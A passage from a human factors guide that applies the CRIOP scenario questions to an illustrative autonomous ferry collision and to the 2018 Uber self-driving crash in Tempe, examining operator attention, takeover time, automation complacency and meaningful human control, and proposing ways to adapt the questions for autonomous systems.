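| Action | 31. Are shortcuts possible? | Yes. The operator can dismiss the alert without opening the camera |

The answer to question 7 reveals a problem in the automation. The rules of navigation require an overtaking vessel to keep clear, so the software treats this boat as one that will. The questions expose the misleading label, but none is directly about why the software treats the boat this way. The group needs an engineer present to explain it.

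Question 23 reveals an error that people might not expect. Stopping is a natural response when an automated ferry meets something it cannot handle, and it was the right response to the log in front of milliAmpere2. But when a boat is approaching from behind, a stationary ferry stays in the boat's path and the gap closes at 12 metres per second instead of 9. An operator who stops the ferry then is applying a good rule in the wrong situation, and a large red stop button would make this error more likely.

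### The operator takes control

The second event runs from 62 to 68 seconds, when the operator takes control and orders the turn. Under observation, the answer to question 9 (whether the information arrives in time) is that the link delays the camera picture by two seconds, so the boat is 18 metres closer than it looks. Under interpretation, one participant answers question 13 (whether the operator could misinterpret the information) by pointing out that the panel shows "manual control" without naming the ferry.

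For planning, question 22 covers how missing information affects the decision. The operator is watching the rear camera and can't see whether another vessel is beside the ferry, where the ferry is about to turn. An operator on deck would turn their head to check. A remote operator has to open another view or accept the risk.

The action questions are the most productive at this event. The engineer answers question 25, whether the action is necessary, by explaining that the automation avoids objects ahead but does not respond to a boat astern. Several participants had assumed it would respond. Question 28, on acting incorrectly, reveals that the steering panel stays connected to the last ferry the operator selected. An operator who has just been dealing with ferry B could therefore turn ferry B by mistake.

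Question 33, on whether the operator can verify the result, reveals a smaller problem. The order leaves the centre at 68 seconds and reaches the ferry at 70, so the operator cannot see the ferry begin to turn before 72. An operator who expects an immediate response may conclude that the order failed and send it again. If the panel adds the two orders together, the ferry will turn too far.

### If the boat hits the ferry

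The group also has to consider the outcome described in B2. After the impact, the operator has to check the cameras and sensors for damage, inform the passengers, contact the vessel traffic service or emergency services, and bring the ferry to a safe state. By answering question 20 (which decisions the operator must make), the group can see that these tasks need to be put in order and that nobody has done this in the example.

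Question 26 is about alternative actions. The host could speak to the passengers, which would leave the operator free to call for help. Question 1 is about who receives the information, and this includes the people watching from the riverbank. They will probably phone the emergency number, so rescuers may hear of the collision before the centre calls them and may not know whom to contact about the ferry. The outline also gives the emergency number as 113, the Norwegian ambulance number, but a centre responsible for a ferry in Stockholm would need 112.

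### The performance shaping factors

The factor questions help the group find out why the operator might respond late or badly. Question 37, under training, is whether the operator has trained for this specific task. In the example, operators have practised taking over one ferry in a simulator, but never while another ferry needed help. Long quiet periods make such practice more important. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators on long ocean passages to oversee several ships, seldom intervene, and therefore lose skills and "ship sense". River crossings are much shorter, but an operator who rarely steers could lose skills too.

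Question 57, whether goals conflict, applies to a real case in Norway. Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* describes a contract for the Lavik–Oppedal ferry route under which the operating company may face penalties of up to NOK 240 million if it misses its automation targets. The researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos ask whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions, but they do not report that anyone has hesitated. In the example, though, an operator who waited six more seconds to see whether the boat would turn would use up the whole margin.

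Question 58 is about guidelines for prioritising tasks. The centre has none for choosing between ferries, so an operator has to decide alone whether a sick passenger on ferry B can wait. Question 54 is about the consequences of late communication. If the operator is already talking to someone on another ferry, the host's call at 50 seconds goes unanswered. In answer to question 59, on time of day, a mariner mentions boats that travel without lights, which the rear camera might not show at night.

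Some questions need interpretation. Question 67, whether decisions depend on onshore personnel, makes sense on an offshore platform, but here the operator is onshore, so the answer is always yes. Question 62, whether the workload is acceptable, has no single answer because the workload depends on the other two ferries. The group should answer it once for a quiet period and once for a moment when two ferries need help.

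### The time budget

Question 61 asks whether the operator has enough time. A time budget makes the answer easier to check:

Margin = time until harm − time to notice, understand, decide and act

In this example, the available time starts when the automation detects the boat, 60 seconds before impact. Those 60 seconds have to cover the delay before the alert appears and the time to act, which includes the delay on the link and the time the ferry takes to move.

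For the second calculation, a passenger on ferry B has collapsed, as in B6, and the operator is talking to the person's companion when the alert arrives. The operator takes longer to notice the alert and to work out what is happening to ferry A, and also spends three seconds moving the steering panel from ferry B to ferry A. All values are illustrative.

| Step | Only ferry A needs attention | Ferry B needs attention too |
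|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the centre | 2 s | 2 s |
| Operator notices it | 8 s | 20 s |
| Operator understands that the boat is not turning | 15 s | 20 s |
| Operator decides what to do | 7 s | 7 s |
| Operator takes control and orders a turn | 6 s | 9 s |
| Order reaches the ferry | 2 s | 2 s |
| Ferry moves clear | 14 s | 14 s |
| **Total** | **54 s** | **74 s** |
| Time until impact | 60 s | 60 s |
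| **Margin** | **6 s** | **−14 s** |

When the second ferry calls, the boat hits ferry A 14 seconds before it could have moved clear. Asking the operator to be more alert would not solve this. If the other steps took the same time, the operator would have to notice the alert within six seconds while talking to a distressed passenger, which is faster than they notice it on a quiet shift.

Even in the first column, the margin is small. It would disappear if the steps took about 11% longer in total, and workshop estimates are rarely that accurate. The group should also avoid planning around typical times, because roughly half of all responses will be slower. Estimating how often an operator would be too slow requires data on how response times vary and a method other than CRIOP.

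In the first column, the operator has only 30 seconds to notice, understand and decide. In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues write that the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 took two minutes to decide what to do, and regard this as an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress. In their project report, they put the minimum time to gain situation awareness in a crisis at 2 to 10 minutes, based on an alarm standard and accident investigations.

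If the operator took two minutes over those three steps, the whole response would take 144 seconds and the automation would have to detect the boat almost 1,300 metres away. On a winding river that may be impossible, and a boat that far away could still change course many times. The two-minute figure may be too strict here, since steering away from one boat is simpler than landing an aircraft without engines. Even so, the 30-second figure needs testing before anyone relies on it.

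A simulator is well suited to that test. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, studied a sequence of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry, with a simulated remote operator and simulated passengers. A person fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers evacuated and the ferry lost its connection to shore. A CRIOP group could use a similar exercise to time each step, first with one ferry in trouble and then with two.

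The group can also use the budget to compare remedies. A better alert and a rear camera that opens automatically might reduce the time to notice from 20 to 12 seconds and the time to understand from 20 to 13. That would save 15 seconds, turning the 14-second shortfall into a margin of one second. A sensor covering the blind spot would detect the boat 30 seconds earlier, leaving a margin of 16 seconds without requiring the operator to do anything faster.

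The operator could also sound the horn before working out whether the boat will turn. Even with ferry B calling, the horn could sound 29 seconds after detection (2 for the alert, 20 to notice it, 3 to switch ferries, 2 to press the button and 2 for the link). The boat's driver would then have 31 seconds to react. If the automation sounded the horn as soon as it detected the boat, the driver would have the full 60 seconds.

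### The weak points

The scenario section of the report could list these findings, with illustrative ratings and responsibilities:

| Weak point | Questions | Recommendation | Importance | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: The automation cannot detect a boat in the blind spot behind the ferry and does not respond to one it detects there | 9, 10, 25 | Fit a rear sensor, and have the automation sound the horn when a boat astern is on a collision course | High | Ferry builder |
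| W2: An operator helping a second ferry responds 14 seconds too late to prevent a collision | 58, 61, 62 | Have a second person take passenger calls; until then, limit each operator to one ferry under way | High | Operations manager |
| W3: The steering panel stays connected to the last ferry selected, so an order can reach the wrong ferry | 13, 28, 49 | Show the ferry's name on the panel and give each ferry its own horn button | High | Interface designer |
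| W4: The alert looks and sounds routine, does not show the time to impact, and appears beside a misleading label | 2, 4, 7, 15, 47 | Give collision alerts their own sound, show the seconds to impact, and remove the "giving way" label | High | Interface designer |
| W5: The operator has to search for the rear camera and can dismiss the alert without looking at it | 31, 46 | Open the rear camera beside the alert without covering the pictures from other ferries | Medium | Interface designer |
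| W6: The host cannot reach an operator who is already on a call | 52, 54 | Give the host an emergency button that interrupts other calls | Medium | Communications engineer |

The group should check the recommendations against one another before it finishes. The emergency button in W6 could interrupt the person helping the collapsed passenger on ferry B. The interruption would do much less harm if a second person took the passenger calls, as W2 recommends. A horn that sounds for every passing boat would soon annoy residents and lose its value as a warning, so the group needs to test how often the automation would sound the horn recommended in W1.

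W2 will probably meet the most resistance, because the centre saves money only if each operator can supervise several ferries. Management may reply that two ferries will rarely need help at the same time. The group can answer by attaching the time budget to the finding and asking for a simulator trial before the centre adds a second ferry.

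## What the questions catch and miss when people supervise automation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). As with a platform or a ferry, a machine did the work and a person was supposed to notice when it went wrong, although here the person watched from inside a single car. The crash is a good test of CRIOP's scenario questions because the record tracks both the machine and the person to within fractions of a second.

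### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The road was dry and lit, and the automated driving system reported no faults. The operator had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

A STEP diagram of the crash needs separate rows for the automated driving system and the operator. The numbers in brackets are seconds before impact, and those for the operator's gaze are approximate.

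| Actor | 6.0–5.2 s | 4.2–2.5 s | 1.5–1.2 s | 1.0–0.2 s | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Detects an object (5.6) and classifies it as a vehicle, then as unknown (5.2) | Switches between vehicle, unknown and bicycle, and predicts no collision | Plans to steer around the object (1.5), then predicts a collision and holds back braking (1.2) | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown (0.2) | Disengages when the operator steers |
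| Safety operator | Looks down (6.0) | Keeps looking down | Keeps looking down | Looks up (1.0) | Steers left (0.02) and brakes 0.7 s after impact |
| Pedestrian | Crosses the turning lanes | Enters the lane next to the car's (3.9) | Enters the car's lane (1.5) | Looks towards the car | |

The system had more than five seconds of data on the pedestrian, but it discarded her previous positions every time it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

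When the system finally predicted a collision, it held back braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if hard braking would prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe.

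Without that one-second delay, the car might have stopped before hitting her. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes acted at once. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it hit her at 39 mph.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (watching a machine too little, usually because it rarely fails) as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's light supervision of testing.

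### Applying the tables

Suppose a CRIOP group had met a few months earlier to analyse a scenario of someone crossing the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The group could easily have thought of this scenario, because Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and had practised for them with motorised dummies. The table lists the NTSB's findings beside the question numbers from the 2011 edition by Johnsen and colleagues; the July 2025 edition keeps the same numbers.

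| Finding | Questions | Would the group have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave no alert when it began to hold back braking | 10 | Yes |
| The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | 9, 61 | Yes |
| Without the operator, nothing would have braked hard | 27 | Yes, if an engineer who knew the software was there |
| Using the tablet took the operator's eyes off the road | 11, 58, 62 | Yes |
| Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one | 62, 69 | Perhaps, as a problem of workload or support |
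| Operators used phones while supervising | 11, 34 | Only if somebody admitted it |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings | 71 | Perhaps, when asked what operators learn about their own errors |
| The operator had become complacent | 17 | Unlikely, since the question is about information, not the machine |
| The software discarded an object's history | None | No |
| The software made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks | None | No |
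| Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan | None | No |

Questions 10 and 27 gave the group its best chance of spotting the danger. To answer question 10, on what happens if the information does not appear, an engineer would have had to explain that the system holds back braking without alerting anybody. To answer question 27, on what happens if the operator does not act, the same engineer would have had to say that the car carries on into the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The two answers together would have given the group good reason to object to the design.

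The table probably makes the method look more effective than it is, because anyone who knows how the crash happened can see which question leads to it. A real group would have had dozens of answers to consider and no sign that these two mattered most.

The questions best cover the alert, the tablet and the time available, which resemble the alarms, screens and deadlines of an offshore control room. They are weakest on how the machine reached its decision and how the operator's attention changed over weeks of uneventful driving.

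### Two causes of the gaps

One cause is the rule, in both editions, that the group asks about the four functions of the Simple Model of Cognition only at events that involve the control room operator. The NTSB's timeline has nine entries for the automated driving system between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact. A group following the rule would have skipped all nine, because the operator did nothing new in that time. If the group had drawn the scenario with an attentive operator, it would have started with her response to the pedestrian and judged it adequate. If it had started with the alert, it would have examined a moment when no response could help.

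The 2011 edition partly addresses this by describing actors as influencing events through omissions as well as actions and decisions. A group may therefore add "operator does not notice the pedestrian" to the diagram and ask the questions there, but somebody has to think of the omission first. The prompt to consider alternative actions doesn't help much, because the group uses it for each operator action already on the diagram.

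The other cause is the choice of scenario, because CRIOP's criteria favour busy events. The 2011 edition suggests a missing colleague or a peak workload, and mentions simultaneous incidents and extensive communication as ways to make the scenario complex enough. The Tempe crash would have met most of the other criteria, since it was physically possible, specific to the route, potentially fatal and dependent on the operator for its outcome. But it involved one pedestrian on a quiet road, with no alarms and nobody to talk to.

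A group that followed the criteria would have made the scenario busier, perhaps by adding a sensor fault or a call from a supervisor. That would have changed what the group was examining, because an operator dealing with a sensor fault is at least attending to the car.

It is sensible to prefer busy scenarios because they reveal problems with alarms and workload. A workshop cannot reproduce weeks of uneventful driving, and a quiet watch gives the group nothing to record. But the criteria come from a method for handling crises, where the operator already knows that something is wrong, and in supervisory control noticing the problem may be the hardest part.

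### Long watches in which nothing happens

No question in the tables is about the time between events. The closest are question 11, on problems with attention, and question 62, on whether the workload is acceptable. Most people would take "acceptable" to mean "not too high". The Tempe operator had not needed to touch her tablet for 19 minutes, so a group could truthfully have called her workload acceptable and gone on to the next question.

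The operator seems to have started the trip with a habit of looking away, which fits the details better than monotony does. She was already looking down at the console before she left Uber's premises. Her longest glance, of 26.5 seconds, came on the first of two loops, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Her inattention therefore did not build up over a tiring shift. She may have learned the habit on earlier trips, of which she had completed 73 on this route. An assessor who asks only how long the operator must monitor the system would miss this.

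Studies of partial automation have found different effects on drivers, so the crash does not show that every supervisor stops watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It reports that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and others did not.

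Operators may have good reason not to admit to distractions when asked. Uber could dismiss them for using a phone while operating a vehicle. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had done so, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. An operator asked in front of managers whether personal motivation could affect the work (question 34) is unlikely to mention watching television.

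### Knowing what the machine is doing and will do next

The tablet showed the operator the car's route and movement. The NTSB's description does not mention any display of how the system classified objects or where it expected them to go. If she had been watching the road, she could have seen the pedestrian clearly and still had no way of knowing that the system had not correctly identified what was in front of the car. She would have had to decide whether to wait for the car to brake or to brake herself.

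Question 15, on whether the operator has everything needed for a correct interpretation, partly covers this. A thoughtful group might answer that the operator needs to know whether the car has recognised a pedestrian. But the group would more naturally apply the question to information about the outside world, because that is what operators have to interpret in a conventional control room. Similarly, Question 10 leads to the missing alert only if someone thinks of the machine's own decision as information the operator should have.

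The division of work also changed during the emergency. The system drove the car until 1.2 seconds before impact, relied on the operator for the next second, and then began to slow the car gently. Nobody told the operator that the job had passed to her. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes that researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to the person or to the machine, and uses an experiment with a simulated control task to examine a range of levels in between. CRIOP has no question about which level applies at a given moment. The closest is Question 65, on whether roles and responsibilities are clear, but it is about emergency response and assumes that the roles belong to people.

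Johnsen and colleagues recognise the problem elsewhere in the 2025 edition. Their table of accidents describes the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a classic case of "automation surprise", because an automatic system acted without pilot input and without clearly indicating that it had. The scenario questions still don't cover what the automation will do if nobody intervenes, despite the new heading "Projection of future".

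### Too much trust and too little

Question 17, on how the operator judges the reliability of information, works well for a pressure sensor that has given two false alarms, but less well for a machine that makes its own decisions. The operator then has to judge how competent the whole system is and in which situations. For example, an automated car may handle traffic lights perfectly but fail to recognise a person with a bicycle.

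An operator can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Across its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two, one of them after the operator had taken control. An operator who knew this record could reasonably have concluded that the danger came from other drivers. The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring and concluded that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

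Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured a related effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did simulated flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught faults very well in either case. This last result matters for Tempe, where Uber had also given the person watching the road a tablet to operate. It also suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention, which a designer can influence.

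Uber's distrust of its own system also contributed to the crash. The company held back emergency braking because it expected false alarms. Its engineers therefore relied on the operator, who behaved as if she could rely on the system. Either assumption might have been tolerable alone. A CRIOP group would have included both sides, but question 17 would not have prompted them to compare their assumptions because it concerns only the operator's.

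The term "complacency" has some of the faults that Woods and colleagues found in "human error". It can sound like an explanation when it mostly describes what the person did, and people apply it after something has gone wrong. Most of Uber's earlier trips ended safely, including trips with operators who were looking at phones, and no one wrote a report about those operators' complacency.

### Regaining control

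An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because a machine was running it. To take over, they must first work out what is happening, which may take longer than the action itself. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, until it failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while using the system.

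In that experiment, automation reduced people's understanding of the situation but not their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If that is right, a group could answer all the observation questions favourably for an operator who sees everything on the screen but cannot take over well.

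Takeover times in automated cars vary widely in experiments. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at motorway speed and asked them to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower when they had been reading. Drivers respond faster in emergencies, so the longest times do not apply directly to a crash. However, the study measured only the time until people switched to manual control, and someone who has taken control may still not understand the traffic.

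The Tempe recordings also include a takeover about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging and she took control 3 seconds later. This is only one response in an ordinary situation, but it allows a rough check under question 61, on whether there is enough time. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking, according to the NTSB.

| When an alert sounds | Time left after a 3-second response | Time the car needs to stop |
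|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s before impact, as happened | None | 2.1 s |
| 1.2 s before impact, when braking was held back | None | 2.1 s |
| 5.6 s before impact, at first detection | 2.6 s | 2.1 s |

Only an alert at first detection would have left enough time, but the system had then classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path, so it would not have sounded one. A group that stopped at question 10, having found that the alert was missing, would probably recommend adding one at 1.2 seconds. That would have looked like a good solution but come almost four seconds too late for this operator to stop the car before the impact. An attentive operator would not have needed an alert, because by the NTSB's estimate she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

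Question 61 therefore catches the problem if the group answers it with numbers and assumes the operator is initially looking elsewhere. But its wording, about time to "carry out the task", encourages the group to count only the time needed to press the brake.

Question 33, on whether the operator can verify the result of an action, is also more helpful than it looks, because switching on the automation is itself an action. A group can therefore ask how the operator would know, minutes later, that the automation was still handling the road properly. In Tempe, the operator could tell only by watching it drive.

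### Do the laboratory results apply to real plants?

Many researchers describe a trade-off as machines take over more of a task. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, but it also went with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. The Tempe car was well past that point, since it both chose its actions and carried them out.

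The trade-off has become a standard starting point for design. For example, in a conference paper on keeping people central to industrial automation, Johnson (2025) presents it as a clear finding of earlier research. Johnson relies on the same meta-analysis, so the paper shows how widely researchers accept the result but adds no independent evidence for it.

Jamieson and Skraaning disagree, because they looked for the trade-off in realistic nuclear plant simulators and did not find it. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from a simple task do not scale up to a power plant. They would rather observe people at work in complex settings and draw design principles from that. They also point out that applying reasonable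 selection criteria to a much larger body of research left only 18 studies in the meta-analysis.

Their objection is serious for offshore control rooms, which resemble a nuclear plant more than a laboratory task. Plant operators work in crews, know the process well and have procedures for most faults, which may be enough to make up for what the automation takes away. However, a crew that enters a simulator for an experiment expects something to go wrong, whereas the Tempe operator had every reason to expect another uneventful lap. A simulator study that finds no trade-off is therefore weak evidence about people who have stopped expecting failures.

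The evidence probably doesn't justify assuming that more automation always makes operators worse at taking over, or that experienced crews are immune. A lone operator with little to do resembles the laboratory participants more than a nuclear crew does, so the trade-off deserves more weight for test cars and remote operation centres than for a well-staffed control room.

### Fading skill and several machines per operator

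People who rarely do a task by hand may become worse at it. Endsley and Kiris name loss of skill and loss of situation awareness as possible reasons why operators struggle after automation fails, but their experiment concerned awareness. Questions 37 and 38 cover whether the operator has been trained for the task and whether the training was adequate. An operator who completed an excellent course two years ago and has not used it since would pass both. The group would have to ask when the operator last did the task and how well it went.

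The Tempe crash provides no evidence of fading skill. The NTSB ruled out the operator's driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes, and Uber had rewarded her overall performance a few months before the crash. Better vehicle handling would not have helped her because she was looking at a phone. If a group had identified skill as a weak point and recommended more emergency driving practice, Uber could have fully followed the recommendation and still had the crash.

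The crash also gives no direct evidence about one person supervising several machines, since the operator had only one car. In the ferry example, questions 58, 61 and 62 exposed the problem because the group calculated the workload with a second vessel in trouble, a calculation the tables did not require. The tables refer to "the task" and "the event", as if the operator had one at a time. The 2025 edition's question about operators who control several facilities is in the general checklists, so a group that runs only the scenario analysis would not see it.

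An operator supervising several machines also has to remember which one is doing what. Someone who turns from one ferry to another has to rebuild their understanding each time, even if neither ferry is in trouble. Answers to question 62 might show that this is tiring, but they would not show that the operator had carried over a belief about one vessel to another.

### Failures that start in design or company policy

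Many of the decisions that led to the crash were made months earlier, away from the car. Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from the two systems. These obstacles were real, but Uber did not replace all the safety functions it had removed. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

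A CRIOP group could discover the missing system during the barrier analysis, probably through question 27. But that analysis starts from the weak points the group has already found by asking about the operator, so it may miss a design fault that doesn't show up as a difficulty for the operator. For example, no operator could have noticed that the software discarded an object's history, and a software engineer might not have thought it relevant to a discussion about the driver.

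After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, after its engineers knew which case they had to solve, so it doesn't show how the car would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Still, the simulated car braked without any action from the operator, and none of the 71 questions in the 2011 edition would have led directly to the software changes.

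Problems with company policy are even harder to identify using the tables. The NTSB found that Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan, and that it rarely checked the recordings from cameras pointed at its operators. Question 71 might have revealed the lack of checking, because operators can report that they receive no information about their own errors. To identify the other problems, a project would need CRIOP's general checklists on job organisation or a separate review of how the company manages safety.

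The decision to remove the second operator shows how a sensible answer to each question can still miss the main point. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another sat beside them and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A group reviewing the new arrangement would have asked whether the tablet was easy to use (46) and whether the workload was acceptable (62), and might reasonably have answered yes to both. The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified recording. But the second person had also helped watch the road and served as a reminder to the driver to keep watching it, and neither role was on the list of tasks that Uber combined.

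## How to adapt the questions for autonomous systems

The July 2025 edition of CRIOP already has questions about several of the gaps that the Tempe crash exposed, including whether operators can tell what an automated system is doing. But Johnsen and colleagues put these questions in the general checklists, where a group working through a scenario will not see them. An assessor can therefore start by adding some of these questions to the scenario analysis, and write new ones only for the gaps that remain.

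### What the 2025 edition already has

| Addition | Where it is | Does it reach the scenario questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, takeover and graceful failure (C6 to C6.3) | Checklist on control and safety systems | No |
| Meaningful human control (G9) | General questions and definitions | Only through the older question on available time (61) |
| Control of several facilities (G13) | General questions | No |
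| Cummings's taxonomy of AI hazards | Overview chapter | No |
| Kirwan's guidelines on people working with AI | Appendix C | No |
| Autonomous ferry scenarios | Appendix B | They supply events but no new questions |
| Fatigue (73) | Performance shaping factors | Yes |

The most useful additions are C6 to C6.3. C6 is whether the automation's logic and actions are transparent enough for operators to understand what it is doing and why. C6.1 is whether the operator can easily take over in an emergency, and C6.2 is whether the company uses operators' feedback and incident data to improve the system. C6.3 is whether the system "fails gracefully", meaning that it loses its abilities gradually while a person stays in control. Johnsen and colleagues connect these questions to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems.

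A checklist question gets one answer for the whole system, which can be true but unhelpful. Uber could truthfully have answered yes to C6.1, because its automation disengaged as soon as the operator turned the wheel, but that answer would not have shown that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. In a scenario, the group can ask whether the operator could take over at that moment, which is much harder to answer with a general yes.

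C6.1 also combines several things. One follow-up question is whether operators can easily override automated actions, but a note beneath it says they should not normally override safety systems. "Yes" may therefore be a good answer for a ferry's navigation software but a bad one for an emergency shutdown. A scenario makes clear which system the group is discussing.

G13 covers operators who control several facilities. Its list of difficulties includes handling two disturbances at once, confusing one facility with another, misunderstanding who is responsible, and working in isolation. Most of these apply equally well to someone supervising three ferries, so the assessor can reuse them with little rewriting.

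### Meaningful human control and the ten minutes

Johnsen and colleagues define meaningful human control as the ability of a system, including its technology and organisation, to be controlled by people so that they can avoid accidents, given human abilities and limitations. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control in Digitalization, Automation/AI, and Remote Oversight*, prefer this concept to the AI Act's "human oversight" because it covers designing the technology and the organisation to keep people in control. For example, Uber had given the Tempe operator the job of overseeing the car, but the car's design left her almost no chance of correcting it unless she was already watching the road.

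In the 2025 edition, Johnsen and colleagues name scenario analysis as one way to check whether meaningful human control is possible. The criteria in G9 are enough time, the right mindset, a suitable organisation, and the information to act before an incident occurs. The scenario tables do not mention meaningful human control, so the facilitator should bring G9 to the session and return to it once the group has finished the diagram.

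The definition also ties this control to a reaction time of ten minutes. In their report on the project behind the update, Johnsen and colleagues base this time partly on EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, which they say allows six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. That rate limits how often alarms may arrive, but it doesn't measure how long people need to understand one. The 2025 checklist cites the same guide for a goal of fewer than one critical alarm in ten minutes, but accepts two as manageable. By the same arithmetic, that would leave five minutes for each.

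Their other evidence is mixed. They note that automatic radar plotting aids at sea typically take one to three minutes to identify a risk of collision, and conclude that people cannot be expected to react faster in an unstructured environment. But a plotting aid needs that time to track a vessel, so it is little evidence of how fast a person can recognise danger on a camera. Their range of two to ten minutes depends on the task, and they argue that nobody should blame operators if a poor system or poor training leaves them less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. Johnsen and Park write only that observing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis "can take 10 minutes".

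If ten minutes were a strict minimum, nobody could have meaningful control of a car. A group can still use the figures to decide how much evidence it needs. The following thresholds are a proposal and not part of CRIOP:

- **More than ten minutes:** an ordinary time budget, based on the operators' estimates, is probably enough.
- **Two to ten minutes:** the group should ask for response times from a simulator or a drill.
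- **Less than two minutes:** the group should look for a barrier that works without the operator, unless tests show that operators respond in time even when they are busy or bored.

The ferry collision falls in the last band, since the operator has only 60 seconds after the automation detects the motorboat.

### Cummings's taxonomy and Kirwan's guidelines

The engineer Mary Cummings sorts the hazards of AI into inadequate oversight, design, maintenance and testing. Johnsen and colleagues reproduce her taxonomy in the 2025 edition and illustrate it with Cruise, a company that ran self-driving cars in San Francisco. One of its cars failed to recognise an articulated bus and drove into it. The sensors and software were poorly integrated, which is a design failure. Maintenance was inadequate because nobody had retrained the neural networks for articulated buses, although these are common in the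 city. Testing was inadequate because the company's tests had not exposed the problem. Cruise also operated without an adequate safety culture or regulatory checks, which is a broader failure of oversight.

As the bus example shows, one event can fit under several headings, so a group that recorded a weak point under each one would count the same problem more than once. The taxonomy works better in the barrier analysis, after the group has found that the automation could misjudge something. The group can then use the four headings to look for causes on the left side of the bow-tie diagram. For the ferry, under "testing", the group would ask whether anybody had tried the software with an overtaking boat that did not give way.

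Barry Kirwan, a human factors specialist with a background in aviation who co-wrote the 2025 edition, wrote the guidelines in Appendix C. They draw on HAIKU, a project on teamwork between people and AI. The appendix includes a 50-point checklist, which SINTEF describes as information that users can consider if they need it, so a project can follow CRIOP without using the appendix.

Johnsen and colleagues allow 22 hours for the 236 questions in the general checklists, or about five and a half minutes each. At that pace, going through all 50 points in the appendix during the workshop would take more than four and a half hours. It is better for the human factors expert to read the appendix beforehand and bring only the points that fit the system. More points are likely to fit when an AI system advises the operator than when simple software steers a ferry between two docks.

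### Three ways to adapt the tables

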